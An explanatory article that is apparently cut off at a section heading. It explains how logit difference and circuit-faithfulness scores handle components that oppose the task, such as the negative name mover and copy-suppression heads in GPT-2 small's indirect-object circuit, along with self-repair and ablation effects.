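# How logit difference and circuit faithfulness scores treat components that work against the task

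## Circuits, opposing attention heads and the test task

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. For a language model, the result is usually a circuit, a subset of the model's components or of the connections between them that researchers claim carries out a given task. They test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit, running what remains on the task, and comparing its score with the whole model's. This comparison is harder to interpret when some components consistently push against the right answer, because leaving them out can raise a score that adds up pushes in both directions. Much of the evidence on such components comes from one model, GPT-2 small, and one small task, choosing the right one of two names.

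### How a transformer adds up its answer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *d*, the first token is e^*d* times as probable as the second.

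GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head "attends" to the current and earlier positions by distributing a fixed total weight across them. It takes information from those positions and writes a vector at the current one. Its parameters include the QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes given where it attends. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block that processes every position separately.

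All these components write to the residual stream, which is a running sum. It starts at each position as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. Each head and each MLP takes the sum so far as input and adds its own output to it. After the last layer the model rescales the sum and compares it with one stored direction per vocabulary token, the token's unembedding vector. Leaving the rescaling aside, the logit of token *t* is

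$$\text{logit}(t) \approx \sum_c \langle o_c, u_t \rangle$$

where *o_c* is the output of component *c* and *u_t* is the unembedding vector of *t*. Every component therefore has its own share in every logit, and the share can be negative.

A circuit's complement is everything in the model outside the circuit. To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate the complement, replacing its outputs to remove the information in them. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt.

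### The indirect-object task and its circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose indirect-object identification, a task with a simple rule. The model has to continue text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs once, and the wrong answer is John, the subject of the second clause. The prompts came from 15 templates, with the two names in either order so that the model could not identify the answer from position alone.

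The score on this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here Mary's logit minus John's. A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the difference was positive on 99.3 percent of them. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, Mary is about 35 times as probable as John. Mary's average probability was only 49 percent, though, so much of the probability went to tokens other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure.

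The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They describe it as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and then outputting the remaining one. Each head's label gives its layer and number, both counted from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, on the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
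| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by way of the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
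| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated, a case of self-repair |

The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running. When they did knock out every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred John. A score for "the circuit alone" therefore covers these heads plus all of the MLPs. The complement consists of the other heads, together with the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no assigned role.

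Researchers still use the task, although GPT-2 small is long outdated. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) took its candidate heads for the model largely from the 2022 circuit, and also ran the task on five more copies of it with different random seeds.

### Two heads that write against the right name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that affect the logits without going through another head. To find them, they devised a procedure called path patching, which uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The corrupted prompt replaces the original names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats and no answer is right. They ran the model on both prompts and stored every head's output. Then they ran the clean prompt again, using one head's output from the corrupted run and freezing all other heads at their clean outputs, while the MLPs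 recomputed as usual. Any change in the logit difference then comes from that one head. They averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

This swap should lower the logit difference if the head had been supplying the right name. It did so by a large amount for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the swap raised the logit difference by a large amount, so their outputs on the clean prompt must have been lowering it. A component is opposing if its output lowers the logit difference on the task under study, and helping if its output raises it.

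The two negative heads resemble the name movers, except that the sign of their output is reversed. They attend to the same name, and the more they attend to it, the more they write against its unembedding vector. Wang and colleagues used a copy score to check whether this was a general property of the heads. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP and passed it through the head's OV circuit, as if the head attended only to that name. They then counted how often the name was among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the negative version of the score, they first flipped the sign of the OV circuit. The negative name movers scored 98 percent, and an average head 12 percent. So the opposition comes from the heads' weights and applies to names in general.

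In 2022, Wang and colleagues speculated that training might produce heads that work against the right answer because they help the model "hedge". Training minimises the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. Suppose a model's top prediction is right nine times in ten. If the model gives that prediction 99 percent each time, and the true token gets the remaining 1 percent whenever the prediction is wrong, its average loss is about 0.47. If the split is 90 and 10 percent instead, the average falls to about 0.33. A head that makes overconfident predictions less confident could therefore reduce the loss.

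Early results suggested that the heads' role was not limited to this task. Wang and colleagues found that they also lowered the logit of the correct next token on repeated sequences of random tokens. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a negative mover head has a similar but weaker role in a task about the colours of objects. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the same two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, mainly lowered the probability of the country named in the prompt.

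Many components in a model push slightly against any given token, so finding opposition is not in itself a discovery. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) splits the output into the contributions of all feed-forward units and attention channels, and finds thousands of them writing against any given token in any context. A token that had just lost out to another had about the same balance of negative and positive contributions as a rival that had only been a candidate. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are different because each alone moves the logit difference a long way, in a direction that can be predicted from the weights.

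### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave the account of head 10.7 that later work builds on. They studied it on OpenWebText, a public replica of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and concluded that it has one main role there, in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
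2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head writes to the output so as to lower the token's logit.

With "love" pushed down, "war" has a better chance.

The head's weights support the second and third steps. To test where the head attends, McDougall and colleagues gave it a query equal to one token's unembedding vector, which represents the model currently predicting that token. In 95.7 percent of cases, that token drew more attention than any other in the vocabulary. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

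To see how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they deleted everything else that it does. From each position to which the head attends, they kept only the part of its output that lies along that position's own token, and only where that part is negative. They also kept only the positions whose tokens rank in the top 5 percent of what the model already predicts at that stage, and put averages in place of the rest. They compared the result with a full mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. With *D* for the average divergence from the unmodified model,

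$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%$$

The figure is good evidence that copy suppression is most of what the head does, but it depends on the choice of measure. McDougall and colleagues got 82 percent with the net change in loss and 45 percent with the absolute change for each token. When they applied the two halves of the filter to other late heads, many that nobody considers copy suppressors also scored above 50 percent, although head 10.7 scored highest. A stricter test, which let the head's attention depend only on how strongly the model predicts each token, recovered just 25 percent, or 61 percent after adjustments. Something besides the current prediction therefore also affects the head's attention, and McDougall and colleagues say they do not know what it is.

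In the Mary and John example, name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" into the residual stream. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a predicted token that occurs earlier in the text, so it lowers the logit for "Mary". This opposition should grow as the name movers' signal gets stronger. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by reducing the signal from 9.6 and 9.9 in steps until it favoured the other name. The contribution of 10.7 changed in the opposite direction to the signal and was nearly linear, with a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest of the ten later heads they measured. The response of head 11.10 was curved at first, but it was also nearly linear when they controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, because most of the signal reaches 11.10 through 10.7.

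The name task is built so that the copied token is always the right answer, so copy suppression can only lower the score. Ordinary text contains many cases like "love and love", where the obvious copy is wrong. McDougall and colleagues found in 2023 that head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 small's average loss, even though it hurts predictions on almost as many tokens as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most heads do the reverse, which fits the hedging guess. But McDougall and colleagues list rival explanations, including that such heads form early in training to curb crude copying by other heads, and they leave open which is right.

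Whether a copy-suppressing head counts as opposing depends on the task. When a prompt contains a false claim and the model has to recall the true fact instead, suppressing the copy helps. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, 2025) describes heads that favour the true answer in this way, but strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

A whole model can also do badly on the task while its loss improves. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through the training of Pythia 160M, a small open model with saved checkpoints. At step 2,000, its mean logit difference was −0.75 and it picked the right name on only 32 percent of prompts, well below chance. Yet between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell without interruption from 3.73 to 2.68. Heads that copied the repeated name were part of the reason for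 the low task score, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80. These heads oppose the task by promoting John, whereas 10.7 opposes it by demoting Mary, and both effects lower the logit difference.

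## How the logit difference counts a component that opposes the task

Each component has its own share in every logit, so it also has a share in the gap between two logits. In the example prompt, that share depends on how far the component's output points along a single direction, the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John":

$$\text{logit difference} \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_c \langle o_c,\ u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} \rangle$$

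The sum covers everything that writes to the residual stream at the last word of the prompt, including the starting vector. *S* is the scale of the final layer norm, which rescales the residual stream just before the model computes the logits. Apart from constant terms, the sum is exact as long as *S* stays fixed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) derived the equivalent sum for the logit of a single token in *The Hydra Effect*.

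A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change the logit difference, because the subtraction cancels its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other scores partly for this reason. They also think it suits how transformers work, since a component can easily add a fixed amount to the difference but cannot easily multiply it. In their example, a component that always lowers the logit of the repeated name, here John, by 1 adds 1 to the difference whatever the other components do, even though it writes nothing about Mary.

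### An invented ledger

The numbers below are made up, though the total is close to GPT-2 small's real average of 3.56.

| Component | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Helping head A | +2.0 |
| Helping head B | +1.5 |
| Helping head C | +1.0 |
| Opposing head D | −0.9 |
| Opposing head E | −0.6 |
| Everything else | +0.5 |
| **Total** | **3.5** |

The helping heads add 4.5 and the opposing heads subtract 1.5. Another model could also total 3.5 with +20 from its helping heads, −17 from its opposing heads and the same +0.5 from everything else, so the score alone is not enough to tell the two models apart. The "everything else" row may also include large contributions that cancel.

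Percentages of the total are awkward for the same reason. The three helping heads supply 129 percent of the total, and the opposing heads, D and E, supply −43 percent. If D and E stopped writing and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 5.0, even though the model would have lost two heads.

A list of direct contributions like this one misses some components that the task needs, because only outputs at the last position feed directly into the prediction. The duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second "John", so their direct contributions are zero. They matter because later heads use their outputs.

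### When the layer norm changes the scale

The scale *S* is proportional to the length of the residual stream, once the model has subtracted its mean. Removing a component usually changes that length, and with it every other entry in the ledger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect for a head with no attention heads or MLPs after it. If *L* is the original score, *d* the change in the head's own contribution at the old scale, and *S′* the new scale, then

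$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

The derivation is for a single logit, but the result also holds for the difference between two logits. Suppose head C contributes 1.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and removing it shrinks the residual stream enough to make *S/S′* equal to 1.1. The other contributions add up to 2.5, and the new scale raises that sum to 2.75. The logit difference therefore falls by 0.75 instead of 1.0, although no other component has changed its output.

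Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how often ablating one late head in Pythia-160M shrinks the scale *S*. Among the 2 percent of tokens where the head most strongly supported the correct prediction, *S* fell on about 91 percent under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another late head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. A higher score after an ablation therefore does not by itself prove that a component was opposing the task.

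An opposing head may have the reverse effect on the scale. If its output points against what the residual stream already contains, removing it could lengthen the stream, shrink the other entries and hide part of the expected rise in logit difference. This is an inference from the formula, since the measurements above concern heads that were helping. In 2022, Wang and colleagues left the scaling out when they compared head outputs with the name directions. They report that approximations that included it were complicated and produced similar plots.

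### Removing and restoring a component

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. Noising puts an output from the corrupted run into a clean run, and denoising puts an output from the clean run into a corrupted one. The sign of the result depends on the direction and on whether the component helps or opposes:

| Procedure | Helping component | Opposing component |
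|---|---|---|
| Noising: remove the clean output from a clean run | Score falls | Score rises |
| Denoising: restore the clean output in a corrupted run | Score rises | Score falls |

On a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, the logit difference between Mary and John is about zero. If no other component responds, noising head D raises the clean score from 3.5 to 4.4, and denoising it lowers the corrupted score from 0 to −0.9. The two changes have opposite signs even though the head is the same, so a reader who knows only the sign could easily misread one of them.

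Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Noising an opposing head can show that its output was necessary to keep the score as low as it was, which is different from being necessary for the right answer. Denoising can show that the head's output is sufficient to lower the score when the rest of the run contains no useful signal.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in denoising, a component's restored output also reflects clean versions of everything that came before it. Head 10.7's clean output already depends on the name movers having predicted "Mary". When that output is copied into a corrupted run, it pushes "Mary" down although nothing in that run has predicted "Mary", a combination the model would be unlikely to produce by itself.

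Noising and denoising can also identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. Copy suppression resembles the first case because the head needs both a predicted token and an earlier occurrence of it, while name movers and their backups resemble the second.

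General damage can also distort the result. Some corrupted prompts swap the roles of the two names, so the model strongly prefers John. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that damages such a run makes its predictions more uniform, which weakens this preference and raises the score. In a clean run, the same kind of damage lowers the score. Both changes make the patched component look helpful, so a clear result in the opposing direction is harder to dismiss as damage. The separate logits of the two names are still worth checking because they show whether the patch affected Mary, John or both.

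### Direct and total effects

So far the other entries in the ledger have stayed still, except for the change of scale. In a real ablation, later components receive a different input and may write something different. McGrath and colleagues define two effects that keep these cases apart:

- The direct effect is the change in the output when one component's value changes and researchers hold every other component at its original value.
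- The total effect is the change when all later components recompute as usual.

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, while the ledger entries, with the scale fixed, correspond to direct effects. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues used it in 2022, approximates a direct effect but does not exactly match a ledger entry, because the outputs of the MLPs after the patched head still change in response.

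Whatever a later component does in response, it can alter the logits only through something that is finally written at the last position. The total effect therefore splits into parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{own write}} + \sum_{\text{later } i} \Delta_i + \Delta_{\text{layer norm}}$$

Rushing and Nanda call everything after the first term self-repair. They compute it as the total change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

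The sign of self-repair is reversed for an opposing head. Suppose a head subtracts 0.5 from the logit, and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which means that the rest of the model has offset part of the ablation. After a helping head is removed, a negative value means that later components have also got worse, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

Self-repair can occur without a spare component that takes over when another fails. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7*x*, for a total of 0.3*x*. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The other 0.7*x* counts as self-repair, even though the later component has merely stopped subtracting.

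### What happens when the name movers are removed

The negative name mover heads respond in much this way. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" that triggers the negative heads' copy suppression is missing, so the negative heads attend to the name less and suppress it less. Their negative contributions move towards zero, which raises the score.

Wang and colleagues saw the result in 2022. They knocked out all three name movers at once and expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, or about 0.18. Both negative heads became less negative, and head 10.7 even began to raise the logit difference. Wang and colleagues could not explain this compensation at the time. Copy suppression, proposed later, explains why the heads opposed the task less, but does not by itself explain why 10.7 went from lowering the difference to raising it. That head may have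 shifted some of its suppression to John, which would raise the difference.

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues tested the link by changing only the input that the negative heads received from the name movers. They replaced it with its value from a prompt with unrelated names, then compared each head's attention to the two names. On average, attention to "Mary" exceeded attention to the first "John" by only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Nearly all of the heads' extra attention to "Mary" had therefore come from the name movers.

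They also estimated how much of the compensation came from these two heads. For each attention head *c* after the ablated ones, they recorded its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, *x_c*, and after it, *y_c*. The head's share of self-repair is

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the later heads. The shares of 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39 percent. The invented ledger can show how such a figure arises:

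| Part of the ledger | Before | After removing A, B and C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping heads A, B and C | +4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Opposing heads D and E | −1.5 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **3.3** | **−0.2** |

Removing the three heads that mattered most would have lowered the score from 3.5 to −1.0 if later components had not changed their outputs in response. Those changes add back 4.3, of which 1.7, or about 40 percent, comes from the opposing heads. As a result, the score falls by only 6 percent.

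The 39 percent figure is a share of the net change among later attention heads, so it leaves out the MLPs and the final layer norm. Heads whose contributions fell after the ablation reduce that net change, which raises the other heads' shares. It is also somewhat unclear which heads were ablated. McDougall and colleagues write in their main text that they ablated the three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9, which would leave head 10.0 in place.

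### The backup heads

Much of the remaining compensation comes from heads that contributed little before the ablation and then began to promote "Mary". McDougall and colleagues compared the name movers' output weights with the weights that determine where later heads attend. They found that when a name mover writes a name, backup heads attend to that name less, while negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it, and makes the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. Both changes raise the score.

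Researchers only partly understand the signal that controls the backup heads. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues removed the component along Mary's unembedding vector from the signal that later heads received. This had little effect on what most backup heads contributed, so those heads must depend on something else that the name movers write. The negative heads also depend partly on information outside that direction.

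The eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups do not all do the same thing. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and head 11.2 favours John. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. Wang and colleagues chose these heads because each changed the logit difference by more than 2 percent after the knockout and belonged to no other group, a choice they call arbitrary. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, because all the heads in a layer read the same input. Being on the list therefore shows that a head mattered after the knockout, but not that it compensated for the missing heads.

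"Backup" may also be a misleading name for some of the other heads. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that backup heads sometimes move names in more general text without any ablation. The heads also began to do so on the name task when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that stops the later ones. They note that, anecdotally, induction and previous-token heads do not seem to have such substitutes.

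### Why ablating one component at a time understates its effect

Suppose the opposing heads in the example reduce their output in proportion to the signal from the helping heads. Head A supplies 2.0 of the helping heads' total of 4.5, so removing it lowers the opposition from 1.5 to about 0.83. The logit difference then falls by only 1.33, which understates A's direct contribution by a third. Backup heads could make the fall even smaller.

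Compensation can change the order of helping components if they lose different fractions of their effect. For example, another component might add 1.4 to the logit difference by lowering John's logit. It gives the opposing heads no prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so removing it might reduce the logit difference by the full 1.4. An ablation would then rank it above A, although A contributes more in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the problem manageable in most cases, because compensation is usually incomplete and removing an important component still has a visible effect. Rushing and Nanda also expect the most important components to stand out, but they worry more about borderline ones, which a researcher may wrongly include or exclude when some receive more compensation than others.

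The same difficulty affects opposing components. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, head 11.10 suppresses it less, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress it more. On ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues found in 2023 that the route through 11.10 could explain up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss, although it made little difference to a broader measure of the change in predictions. Ablating either head alone can therefore make the pair look less opposed to the task than it is. The next section covers ablating both.

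A direct effect avoids this problem, but it credits A with the whole 2.0 even though A's output regularly triggers a response that cancels part of it. Neither number is the single correct measure of A's importance, because the direct effect measures what A itself adds to the logit difference, and the total effect measures how much the logit difference falls when A is removed.

### Self-repair in larger models

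In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample-ablated whole layers. They measured the logit of the model's own top prediction, without subtracting the logit of a wrong answer. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

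Some of this response came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top prediction and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they produced almost all of the response. In this model, too, removing a helping component weakened the components that opposed it, but these were mainly MLPs rather than two identifiable heads.

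The experiment also shows that self-repair does not require dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed in 2022 that self-repair resulted from dropout, which could still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements in 2024 to single heads and ordinary text, in models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and in Llama-7B. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. They roughly estimated that the change in the final scale alone could offset about 30 percent of a head's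 direct effect.

They also found single neurons that oppose the task. When they ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the final-MLP neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. In Pythia-160M, such neurons often lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The neurons varied by prompt, and none was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. A fixed list of opposing components, like the one for the name task, would miss much of this opposition.

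More recent evidence comes from ordinary runs, in which no component is removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. This measure is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

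To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of the first layer's output the second one received. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second layer's opposition grew almost linearly as they raised the amount and weakened as they lowered it. When they removed the output entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, began to write in the direction of the missing output. The researchers caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally reaches.

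The pattern resembles the response of the negative heads, but cosine similarity covers every direction in the residual stream, while the logit difference measures only one. A layer can reverse much of the previous layer's output without changing the residual stream along the direction that separates Mary from John, so these results don't measure how large the opposing entries would be for any particular task.

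## How a circuit can score above 100 percent

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's score. A circuit can match or exceed that score by leaving out components that work against the task, since omitting them raises its logit difference.

### Three formulas for faithfulness

Write *F(M)* for the full model's average logit difference over the prompts, and *F(C)* for the circuit's average with its complement ablated. In 2022, Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the absolute gap between the two:

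$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

They also gave the circuit's score as a share of the model's, the recovered ratio:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

A third formula first subtracts the score of the empty circuit, which is the model with every component under study ablated. For any metric *m*, the normalised score is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used this form to compare circuits across six tasks whose metrics have different ranges. Its circuits are sets of edges, which are connections between components. Every edge outside the circuit carries its value from a corrupted prompt, so the empty circuit behaves exactly like the whole model on that prompt.

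| Value | Absolute gap | Recovered ratio | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circuit and model score the same | On average, the circuit prefers neither answer | The circuit does no better than the empty circuit |
| 1 | The scores differ by one logit | Circuit and model score the same | Circuit and model score the same |
| Below 0 | Impossible | On average, the circuit prefers the wrong answer | The circuit does worse than the empty circuit |
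| Above 1 | The scores differ by more than one logit, in either direction | The circuit scores above the model | The circuit scores above the model |

These readings assume that the full model scores above zero and above the empty circuit. Only the two ratios show whether a circuit scored below or above the full model. If the model scores 3.5, a gap of 1.0 could mean that the circuit scores 2.5 or 4.5.

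The two ratios agree when the empty circuit scores zero. This is roughly true of the name task as Hanna and colleagues set it up in 2024, where the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name and leaves Mary and John about equally probable. In their gender-bias task, the corrupted prompt instead replaces a word such as "nurse" with "man", which reverses the model's answer from "she" to "he".

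Suppose the full model scores 3.5 on such a task and the empty circuit scores −3.5. A circuit with no preference scores 0, which gives it a normalised score of 50 percent. A circuit that scores 4.5 gets a normalised score of 8.0/7.0, or 114 percent, although its recovered ratio is 4.5/3.5, or 129 percent. When the empty circuit's score is strongly negative, normalising by it moves every score closer to 100 percent, from above and below, so an overshoot looks smaller.

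### Three circuits from the invented ledger

In the invented example, heads A, B and C add 4.5 to the logit difference, opposing heads D and E subtract 1.5, and everything else adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Suppose that ablating the components outside the circuit reduces their contributions to zero and leaves the other contributions unchanged. The empty circuit then scores zero, so the two ratios are the same.

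| Circuit | Score | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | 3.0 | 0.5 | 86% |
| A, B and C | 4.5 | 1.0 | 129% |
| A and B | 3.5 | 0 | 100% |

The circuit with all five heads gets the lowest score because it lacks only the 0.5 from everything else, and nothing offsets that loss. Dropping both opposing heads raises the score to 129 percent. Dropping head C as well lowers it to exactly 100 percent, even though the circuit now leaves out three of the five heads.

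A short calculation shows why. In a ledger that simply adds up, the difference between model and circuit is the sum of what the circuit leaves out. With *c_i* for the contribution of component *i*,

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \notin C} c_i}{F(M)}$$

The circuit of A and B omits contributions of +1.0 from C, −0.9 from D, −0.6 from E and +0.5 from everything else. Their sizes add up to 3.0, nearly as much as the model's whole score, but their sum is zero. So the ratio is 100 percent when the omitted contributions cancel out, as well as when nothing is omitted. It exceeds 100 percent whenever the omitted contributions sum to less than zero.

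### The negative name mover heads in the 2022 scores

GPT-2 small scores 3.56 on the name task, and the 26-head circuit scores about 3.10. Wang and colleagues also listed the circuit's score after removing various heads, including the two negative name mover heads separately and together. The percentages and gaps below for the reduced circuits are calculated from those scores.

| Version of the circuit | Logit difference | Share of the model's 3.56 | Absolute gap |
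|---|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 3.10 | 87% | 0.46 |
| Without 11.10 | 3.13 | 88% | 0.43 |
| Without 10.7 | 3.27 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Without both | 4.07 | 114% | 0.51 |

Removing head 10.7 cuts the gap from 0.46 to 0.29, so by this measure the circuit becomes more faithful without a head that the full model uses. Removing both heads gives a gap of 0.51, close to the whole circuit's. Because the gap is an absolute value, it doesn't show that one of these two versions falls short of the model and the other overshoots it.

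Removing both heads adds 0.97 to the whole circuit's score of 3.10, almost five times the sum of the gains from removing them one at a time (0.03 and 0.17). But the starting point of 3.10 is doubtful. In the same list, the entry for removing only name mover 9.9 gives 2.62 as the score before the removal. By the test's definition, that should be the whole circuit's score, but it doesn't match the 3.10 from the main result. Starting from 2.62, the single removals add 0.51 and 0.65, and the joint removal adds 1.45, about a quarter more than their sum.

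The lower figure fits the other evidence better. In the full model, changing the direct output of head 11.10 alone had a large effect on the logit difference. Because that head is in the last layer, only the final MLP and the final scaling could offset its removal, and it would be surprising if they cancelled nearly all of the effect. On either figure, though, the pair matters more than one would expect from removing each head separately.

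A likely explanation, though only an inference, is that 11.10 suppresses "Mary" more once 10.7 is gone, which hides part of the effect of removing 10.7. Starting from 2.62, removing 11.10 raises the score by 0.51 when 10.7 is present and by 0.80 when it is absent. The reverse can't happen because 10.7 is a layer earlier, so 11.10 can't affect it.

### Why the negative heads pass the minimality test

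The scores without the negative heads come from a test of minimality, which asks whether a circuit contains heads that it does not need. For every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other circuit heads such that removing *v* after *K* changes the score noticeably:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Here *C \ K* is the circuit without the heads in *K*. Removing a set first gives the backup heads a chance to matter.

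Because the test uses an absolute value, a head can pass by raising the score or by lowering it. Head 10.7 passes because removing it after 11.10 raises the score from 3.13 to 4.07, a change of 26 percent of the model's 3.56. The change for 11.10 is 22 percent. Both are larger than the change for any of the three name movers, which is at most 10 percent in the sets that Wang and colleagues chose. Name mover 9.6 passes even though removing it after the other two name movers raised the score, from 1.91 to 2.11, when removing a name mover would be expected to lower it.

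The opposing heads also affected how the researchers tested the helping ones. For most heads, removing the rest of the head's own class was enough, but for induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 they first removed both negative name movers. This gave a score of 4.07, which fell to 3.33 when they removed 5.9 and to 3.83 when they removed 5.8. Self-repair by the negative heads had probably masked part of the induction heads' contribution.

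All 26 heads passed, each with a change of at least 1 percent of the model's score. This is a low threshold, and searching for a suitable *K* makes the test even easier to pass, because a head needs only one favourable set. The minimality test also cannot detect missing heads, because it only removes heads already in the circuit.

### A circuit half the size with a smaller gap

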